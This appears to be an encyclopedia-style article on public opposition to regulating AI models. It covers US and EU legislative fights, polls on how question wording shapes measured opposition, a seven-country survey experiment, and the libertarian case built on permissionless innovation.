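# Public resistance to regulating AI models and why it arises

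## What regulating AI models means and who opposes it

Public resistance to regulating AI models is opposition to government rules on the makers of AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some opponents reject such rules on principle. Others accept that rules may be necessary but object to a particular bill, the level of government that would pass it, or the officials who would enforce it. In most polls, outright opponents are a minority, while a majority distrusts the government as a regulator. Many people who distrust the government in this role do not oppose regulation, so poll results on distrust should not be read as measures of opposition.

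An AI model is a trained system made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer adjusts the weights until they turn inputs, such as a question, into useful outputs, such as an answer. A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a model, and thousands of products can use the same model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

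### Model rules and use rules

Model rules apply to whoever develops a model. One example is California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It places duties on large frontier developers regardless of what their customers do with the models. Use rules apply to whoever uses a model for a particular task. They include state laws on companion chatbots, which cover services that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner.

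The distinction between regulating AI models and regulating their uses has legal consequences. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden several state laws on developers. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, read the draft as leaving companion chatbot laws in place because it did not cover what happens after a model is deployed. Much of the apparent opposition to AI regulation is a preference for regulating uses rather than models.

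### From disclosure to bans

The lightest rules on AI models only require developers to disclose information. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and the industry's accepted best practices, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). Incident reporting goes further by requiring developers to tell the state when something has gone wrong. SB 53 created a channel for companies and members of the public to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

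Mandatory testing requires someone to look for dangerous abilities in a model. Proposals differ mainly over whether that should be the developer, with an outside auditor checking the work, a private firm holding a government licence, or government staff. Liability applies after the harm, when a developer whose model caused damage has to pay for it. It prescribes no particular precaution, but a company that cannot predict what a court will decide may fear it more than a fixed testing duty. The order from light to heavy regulation is therefore only rough, and penalties make it less exact still. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, relied largely on reports and outside checks, yet the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

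Under pre-release approval, a developer may not offer a model until a regulator permits it, much as a drug company waits for the Food and Drug Administration. This position was once respectable within the industry, and OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the think tank CSIS. Bans are the most restrictive option. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and allies proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

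Someone's view of one kind of AI rule is a poor guide to their view of another, so a survey question about whether they support "regulating AI" reveals little about which rules they favour. For example, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, favour laws that make frontier developers publish their safety policies, but they think a treaty prohibiting frontier development would be bad policy and argue against an approval regime for now.

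### The American disputes

The first large fight over a model rule concerned California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill addressed extreme harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and comparable destruction by a model acting with little human oversight.

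Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have reported safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could have sued, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds. SB 1047 thus combined nearly every kind of rule short of an outright ban and pre-release approval. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe to release and been accountable for that decision afterwards.

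The bill passed overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), but the prospect of its becoming law set off what Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, for reasons that in effect make a case for use rules. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

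These complaints are in tension. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy would seem to be a wider law, which would burden more developers. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued against the preference for use rules, saying that once a developer has built an unsafe system, the state can announce restrictions on its use but cannot enforce them on users, let alone on the system. The strength of this argument depends on the harm. A use rule works well enough for a bank that screens loans with a model, because the bank is easy to find and fine. It is less likely to deter someone using a model to plan an attack, who has already decided to break the law.

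Newsom remained open to regulation. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," he told the legislators, and he allowed that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next round of bills, in California, New York and Michigan, moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the SB 1047 controversy. One of those bills was SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

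By then the argument in Washington had turned to which government may make rules at all, and in particular to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Senate rules keep non-budget matters out of such packages, so in June the Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make compliance a condition of receiving funds from a federal broadband programme, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*. The attempt failed. Even some who wanted a federal standard disliked the moratorium. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the ten-year term "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods, according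 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Ted Cruz kept pressing for federal rules to prevent a "patchwork" of state laws.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts that by January 2026 Republican leaders had failed twice to put preemption into must-pass legislation. Trump then signed an executive order telling two of his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. A person's position on preemption doesn't reliably show whether they want AI regulated. Supporters may want no rules at all, or one strong federal rule in place of fifty state ones. Opponents may be concerned about AI safety or about states' rights.

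Administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI began to address them in the spring. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. In June, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In late September, at the unveiling of an accord with the industry, the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils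 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Congress, meanwhile, produced many bills. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version of its core as the FRONTIER Act. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left deployment and use to the states. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block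 unsafe models*). None of these proposals reached a vote, and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had come to the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main frontier AI bills before Congress as of early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

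| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

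Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Eighteen months earlier, Congress had been considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. But the new bills are far from becoming law, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

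### The European Union

The European Union passed one broad law, the AI Act of 2024, which contains both kinds of rule. Its duties for "high-risk" systems depend on how the system is used, for example in hiring or in judging whether someone can repay a loan. Separate duties apply to the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice spells these out. Attitudes in Brussels soon changed. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025), in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, point to a European Commission plan of 2025 that mentioned innovation 62 times in 25 pages and called for simplifying the Act. They attribute the change partly to pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and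 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The postponed duties are use rules, so Europe has not retreated from model rules in particular.

### Four groups of opponents

The phrase "public resistance" tends to combine four groups with different interests and different evidence behind them. The campaign against SB 1047 shows how easily this happens. *A delicate balance*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists the bill's opponents as academics, political leaders and business leaders in the tech sector, and does not include ordinary Californians.

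The general public expresses its views mostly through surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Poll results on SB 1047, for example, varied with the wording. Local opposition to data centres, though often loud, is directed at building AI rather than regulating it.

Developers and open-source users have a more practical stake. Many of them build on open-weight models, and a law on models can change what they can download. SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care over the risks from both a model and altered copies of it. Its shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the wider duty of care still worried people who publish weights, because they cannot recall them.

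Think tanks and writers supply most of the arguments, and those on the American right disagree with each other. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that new technology should be allowed by default and restricted only when harm is shown. Toscano and Stone write for the Institute for Family Studies, which has repeatedly warned against preemption. The institute's report treats the AI industry as a threat to children and working people.

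The industry has the most money at stake, and some of its firms pay for campaigns to persuade voters. It is also divided, sometimes within a single company. OpenAI, which had previously advocated licensing, argued that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz responded to Trump's preemption order by proposing nine policy pillars for a federal law. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

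## How many people oppose regulation, and how the question changes the answer

In American polls from 2026, between 8% and 26% of respondents opposed AI regulation outright. The share depends on what pollsters asked, and especially on what alternatives they offered people who did not want more rules.

### Too much, too little or about right

One way to count opponents is to ask people to judge what the government has already done. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

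Going by the sizes of the groups, roughly half of the 8% who said "too much" were pessimists about AI, so they were not a bloc of technology enthusiasts. The answer was most common, at 12%, among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Only 4% of those who expected a very positive impact gave it. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to say "too much" (9% against 7%), though a gap that small could be chance. Some of the pessimists may dislike government action of any kind, and others may have thought the question was about how much the government does with AI. Both explanations are guesses, because the numbers are small (about 35 people in the very negative group).

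More people said "too much" in a poll of 2,585 registered voters conducted from June 1 to 4 for the news service The Center Square (2026). In that poll, 13% said there was too much government regulation of AI, 23% said about the right amount and 45% said too little. Another 18% were not sure, compared with 1% in the Annenberg survey. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the poll, said many people were undecided because the subject is new. Without the unsure respondents, the split is 16% too much, 28% about right and 56% too little, so undecided voters do not explain the whole difference between the two polls.

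People without a view may explain some of the differences between groups. In The Center Square's poll, 37% of voters under 30 said there was too little regulation of AI, against 55% of those over 65. The share was 30% among Black, 39% among Hispanic and 50% among white respondents. A low "too little" figure can mean that a group contains more opponents, more satisfied people or more people without a view. Women, for instance, were unusually likely to be unsure, at 23%.

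The highest figure for "too little" comes from October 2026. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that 76% of 2,980 Americans in a nationally representative panel gave that answer, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. Different organisations ran these three surveys with different samples, so the rise from 65% to 76% is weak evidence of a trend.

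### Whether satisfaction is a mild form of resistance

The 26% who chose "about the right amount" are harder to classify than the 8% counted as opponents. Including them would raise opposition to about a third of the public. Among Republicans, opposition would rise from 7% to 46%, because 39% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey were content with what the government had done.

There is a good case for counting people who said the government had done about the right amount as opponents of regulation. In early 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the Trump administration wanted any federal framework to be light. People who were content with that situation accepted having few federal rules, and a legislator trying to block a new bill could reasonably cite them in support. The differences by outlook also fit this reading. Among respondents who expected AI's impact to be very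 positive, 53% said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 5% of those who expected a very negative impact.

People who say the government has done about the right amount to regulate AI may be expressing a view of the president more than a view of regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 68% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation worse than Donald Trump. People who think their own party's president is handling a matter well are likely to say the government has done about the right amount, whatever that amount is. Few respondents probably knew in detail which rules existed, and the question did not specify whether "the government" meant Washington or the states. People without an opinion may also choose "about the right amount" because it is the middle option.

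It seems fairest to describe these respondents as not asking for new rules, which is different from opposing them. Many would probably accept a rule that their own side proposed. The Annenberg figures therefore place resistance somewhere between 8% and 34%, depending on the particular rule, as the polls on SB 1047 below show.

### What happens when opponents get a better answer to choose

Someone who opposes AI regulation in principle, and sees few rules now, might well answer "about the right amount" rather than "too much", because "too much" implies that the government has already overdone it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a question that let such people express their opposition in principle. In September 2026 the firm asked 1,074 likely voters whether the government needed to regulate AI or needed to stay out of the way and let the free market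 decide. Of those voters, 64% chose regulation and 26% chose the free market, twice the share who said "too much" in the June poll.

Opposition looks much smaller when the answer options favor regulation. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) gave 2,840 respondents a choice of significant, some or minimal regulation; 57% chose significant, 34% some and 9% minimal. Respondents could not choose "none", and those who would have answered "about the right amount" in another poll could comfortably choose "some", so the public looks almost unanimous. Yet when the same people were asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI but hold the companies chiefly responsible for its safety.

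*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll that asked 1,002 registered voters which of two goals regulation should put first. Protecting the public interest was the choice of 80%, and 19% chose promoting innovation. The 19% are not all opponents of regulation, since a person can want regulation that puts innovation first. The most recent of these surveys, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the simplest wording and found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

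| Survey | Date | Respondents | Answer closest to opposition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Adult citizens | Government has done too much | 8% |
| Verasight | April 2026 | Voters | Minimal regulation | 9% |
| Balara | May 2026 | Registered voters | Promote innovation first | 19% |
| The Center Square | June 2026 | Registered voters | Too much regulation | 13% |
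| Rasmussen Reports | September 2026 | Likely voters | Stay out and let the free market decide | 26% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Americans | Less regulation | 12% |

The share of people who choose the answer opposing regulation varies with its wording and shows no steady trend over time. About one person in ten chooses it when it criticises existing rules or asks for fewer, compared with a fifth to a quarter when it appeals to something people like, such as innovation or free markets. The lower figure is closer to the share who think AI is already over-regulated. The higher figure, still well short of half, is closer to the share who find an argument against regulation appealing.

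### An experiment in seven countries

Americans agree, on average, that AI requires regulation, even though their country is home to most leading AI companies and has a strong tradition of distrusting the state. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave the same survey to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. They first asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4. The American average was 5.40, slightly higher than the German one.

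The core of the study was a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described both the benefits and the risks of that use. The proposals varied in three ways:

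- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- The rules came from either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7. Because the features were assigned at random, any consistent difference in how often people chose safety proposals must be due to their safety purpose.

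Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. These figures are marginal means, the main measure, which give the average probability that respondents chose a proposal with a given feature across all combinations of the other two features. Respondents preferred government authority to that of technology firms by only 3 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin.

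The 12-point gap understates the preference somewhat, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose and the respondent had no choice to make about it. There were eight possible proposals and the survey never paired one with itself, so three of the seven possible rivals to any proposal shared its purpose. If *p* is the chance that safety wins when the purposes differ, then

0.56 = (3/7 × 0.50) + (4/7 × *p*)

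and *p* is about 0.61. When people had to choose directly between safety and innovation, then, they chose safety about six times in ten.

That preference is clear but moderate. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time and the second 44%, so position mattered about as much as purpose. This does not distort the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. The ratings were closer still. Based on the study's estimates, the most popular combination, government rules for safety at the international level, scored about 4.8 out of 7. The least popular, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, scored about 4.5, which means respondents leaned towards supporting it too. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this combination as close to the current American approach.

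#### Differences between countries

The preference for safety varied widely. The last three columns of the table below show the advantage, in percentage points, of the first option over the second. A minus sign means people preferred the second.

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
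| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |

The safety results for India and China fall just short of statistical significance, as do the government results for India and South Africa. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but had the weakest preference for safety, so people can want AI regulated without wanting it restrained. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the weak preference for safety in China and India reflects a wish for growth through technology. They connect Brazilians' openness to letting firms regulate themselves with research showing that people prefer private alternatives where the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

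American respondents sided with the Europeans on safety. Their attitudes differ much less than their laws do, so public opinion alone poorly explains why Europe has a broad AI law and the United States does not.

#### What predicted support

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents within the same country, holding their other characteristics constant, to see who agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. People over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35. Scores were also a little over 0.6 points higher among people with high rather than low education, people with high rather than low income, and people who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher, which counts against the idea that support for regulation comes mainly from ignorance of the technology.

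Support for regulation did not differ significantly by gender, occupation, trust in technology firms, trust in the government, or position on a left–right scale built from questions on income equality, public ownership and self-reliance. People who had little confidence in their government wanted AI regulated about as much as everyone else. The measured characteristics together explained only about 15% of the variation in support, and Lundgren and Tallberg had not specified this part of the analysis in advance, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

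People who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw it as an opportunity. This was the clearest sign of indifference. Some lukewarm answers about regulation may come from people who do not think AI matters much, rather than from people excited about it.

When choosing between proposals, people also preferred safety more strongly if they thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. The preference was 8.5 points weaker among an elite group, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, than among people with none of these. The elite group was also more inclined to choose government over firms. People with influence over policy may therefore be less cautious about AI than the public, but no more hostile to the state.

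#### What the experiment leaves open

Every proposal in the experiment involved regulation, so respondents who wanted no rules could only pick the less objectionable of two options and give both low ratings. The results therefore show what kind of regulation people prefer, but not how many people oppose regulation altogether. The sample also has weaknesses, since Lundgren and Tallberg used commercial online panels and about 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they had read a question to the end. Excluding these people left the findings almost unchanged and made the preferences slightly stronger, as one would expect if careless answers mostly add noise.

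The experiment covered uses of AI in three settings: the workplace, policing and warfare. It is good evidence of support for careful rules on AI use, but only indirect evidence about duties on companies that train frontier models.

### Three polls on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated AI models. Pollsters on both sides of the debate asked about the bill within a few months of each other and got very different results.

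The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned a poll about SB 1047 that was conducted from 9 to 12 August 2024. Of the 1,005 likely voters surveyed, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants the government to regulate AI aggressively, had polled 1,000 Californians and found 59% in favour and 20% against (Future of Life Institute, 2024, *SB 1047 Survey*).

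After critics attacked its earlier polls, AIPI invited Dean Ball to help write the next one. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, supported AI development and was sceptical of regulating it. He and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, agreed on the questions. In the resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported SB1047 and 25% opposed it.

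| | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI, July | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Create a state agency to determine "how AI models can be developed" | Make companies test advanced AI for safety, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they neglected precautions | Require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
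| Argument for | None | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Small startups could face tens of millions in fines; companies and jobs could leave | Harm to innovation, "fear mongering", red tape, companies leaving, damage to small and open-source developers | More concentrated power in the industry, and harm to open-source AI that competition and safety research need |
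| Support | 28% | 59% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Neutral, unsure or no answer | 26% | 22% | 13% |

#### The Chamber's question

Just before asking about the bill, the Chamber told respondents that experts expected AI to bring up to 11 million new jobs and $400 billion of investment to California within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. In the question on the bill, it described startups paying fines for failing to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", then asked respondents for their view "given everything you just read".

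A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. This was partly fair, since the draft before the legislature that summer included penalties and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. But few small startups could have reached the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the Chamber's question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

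The poll is still useful as a test of a campaign message. It indicates how voters might respond if they heard only from the bill's opponents, and even then fewer than half opposed it. It cannot show how many Californians opposed SB 1047 before reading the question, or how many would have opposed it after hearing from both sides.

#### AIPI's questions

AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides, with more words given to the opponents, but its description of the bill was still favourable. Few people object to holding a company liable for a catastrophe it caused after neglecting appropriate precautions. The question did not specify who would judge whether the precautions had been appropriate, which was one of the points in dispute.

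The same survey also shows that the same people can answer differently when the question changes. Support fell from 59% to 47% when AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, and was 52% on whether Newsom should sign it. Opposition also fell, to about 15% on both questions, so most of those who stopped expressing support became unsure rather than opposed. Many supporters apparently liked the sound of the policy but weren't confident enough to say what politicians should do about it.

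AIPI also asked about the bill's provisions separately. Support ranged from 53% for the new regulator to 74% for a general requirement for safety measures. Opposition to the provisions ranged from 5% to 13%, compared with 20% for the bill as a whole. Some resistance to a bill therefore comes from the idea of a large package, or from the arguments against it, rather than from any one duty in it.

#### The jointly worded question

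The September poll is the best evidence of the three because a sceptic had approved the wording in advance. The question mentioned the new board and the lawsuits, and it replaced the opponents' complaint about fear-mongering with a serious argument about open-source AI. Opposition was 5 points higher than in July and support 3 points higher, with fewer people undecided. Both changes could be chance, since the July poll's margin of error was 5.2 points.

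Opponents did better when the follow-up questions gave more detail. When respondents compared fuller arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After AIPI listed prominent people and groups in each camp, along with their arguments, the split narrowed to 48% and 33%. The bill led in every version, but its lead fell from 37 points to 15 as people learned more about who opposed it and why. Voters in a real campaign would have heard this information too, so the first answer in a poll probably overstates how firm support is.

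None of the three pollsters ran a framing experiment, which would have given randomly chosen groups different texts and compared their answers. The polls differed in date and sample as well as wording, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the 31-point gap between the Chamber's and AIPI's first results came from the wording. Sampling error is far too small to explain it. Three other polls from the bill's supporters found 65%, 70% and 77% in favour, according to The American Prospect, so support for this one bill ranged from 28% to 77%. Most people knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them, and their answers were largely reactions to that description.

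In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 44% of California Republicans supported SB 1047 and 33% opposed it. In the poll with Ball, 53% supported it. Among Republicans nationwide in 2026, 7% said the government had done "too much", and 46% said either that or "about the right amount". The 33% who opposed SB 1047 is well above the first figure and well below the second. The polls surveyed different groups in different years, but the comparison suggests that some Republicans who are satisfied with what the government has done will oppose a concrete bill, while many still won't.

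### Asking about the states, and asking about models

Answers about which government should regulate AI depend just as much on wording. The Chamber's poll found that 51% of likely California voters thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. A month later, in the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The condition about Congress probably explains much of the difference, because people can prefer a federal law and still want a state law in the meantime.

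Wanting the federal government to lead on AI regulation is not the same as wanting it to preempt state laws. In the 2026 Annenberg survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to lead and 33% were not sure. But the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* reported in late 2025 that 57% opposed congressional efforts to block state AI regulation through military spending legislation, and only 19% supported them. Some respondents may have objected to the use of a defence bill rather than to preemption itself.

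A larger limitation of the national polls is that almost all of them ask about "AI", which to a respondent may mean a chatbot, a fake video, a hiring program or the data centre down the road. When Navigator Research asked people for their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose a group of dangers that ran from scams to threats to humanity, 35% chose economic damage, and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content and dependence on AI. A law on frontier models would only partly address the first group and would hardly address the others. Someone who wants "more regulation of AI" because of job losses has not said whether a developer should have to test a model before releasing it.

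The SB 1047 polls are the exception, and they show somewhat more resistance than the general polls. About a tenth of Americans say AI is regulated too much or want less regulation, while 20% to 25% of Californians opposed a specific law on models after reading both sides. Part of that difference must come from telling people about the law's costs and naming its opponents, which would raise opposition to almost any law. How much comes from the law being about models is unknown, because no pollster asked the same voters about a comparable rule on how AI is used.

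## The libertarian case against regulating AI models

Few of the 26% of likely voters who chose the free market over regulation in Rasmussen Reports' poll can have done so through political philosophy, given that left–right views did not predict support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Still, libertarian writers have worked out the fullest defence of the free-market answer, and opponents of particular bills often borrow parts of it. The argument has four premises:

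- People may build and use tools without asking permission.
- Anyone who wants to restrict a tool must first show that it does harm.
- Regulators cannot know in advance which uses of a tool will prove valuable.
- Laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination already deal with the harms that do occur.

Someone who accepts all four objects to rules written specially for AI, above all those that apply before anything has gone wrong, but not to law as such.

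### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has defended this position for longer than most. In *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), he argued that people should not need officials' permission to develop and release a new technology unless someone can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm to society. He argued that society can deal with other problems as they appear.

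Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that the law should restrict or ban an innovation until its developers can prove it will cause no harm. In a later book, excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he said innovators should generally be considered "innocent until proven guilty".

Many defenders of precaution would not recognise their view in his definition. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, describe the principle as weighing possible future harms and acting before full certainty, and complain that some policymakers treat any such caution as luddism. Even the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle*, which attacks the idea, quotes Britannica's definition, which refers only to preventive measures against potential risks.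 Under these milder definitions, a precautionary law need not demand proof of safety. SB 1047, for instance, ruled out only unreasonable risks.

Thierer sorts responses to a risky technology into four kinds. Prohibition bans it. Anticipatory regulation controls it beforehand, through measures such as licences and permits. Resiliency prepares people for it through education, labelling and transparency, and adaptation means learning to live with it through experience and changing social norms. He wants governments to start with resiliency and adaptation. In this scheme, a ban on superintelligence is prohibition, and pre-release approval is anticipatory regulation. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 is harder to classify, because it is compulsory but mostly produces information. Thierer says that where regulation is unavoidable, disclosure should generally take precedence over more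 restrictive rules, so his theory gives weaker grounds for opposing SB 53 than for opposing almost any other rule on AI models.

### When precaution is allowed

Permissionless innovation makes an exception for some severe harms, and much of the dispute over frontier models is about whether they fall under that exception. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer said the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His book cites restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas as obvious examples. In the interview he put weaponised robots in the same category, but he dismissed the effort to limit computing power as a "war on computation" and denied that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous.

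A pandemic started with a model's help would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether one is likely or imminent. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can apply Thierer's test and reach his conclusion without being libertarians.

The requirement of high probability is the weak point of the test. Thierer also wants regulators to weigh costs against benefits, which means counting the size of a harm as well as its likelihood. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths. That event is not highly probable, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending heavily to prevent it. The two tests therefore give different answers for unlikely catastrophes, the kind of risk that most worries supporters of model rules.

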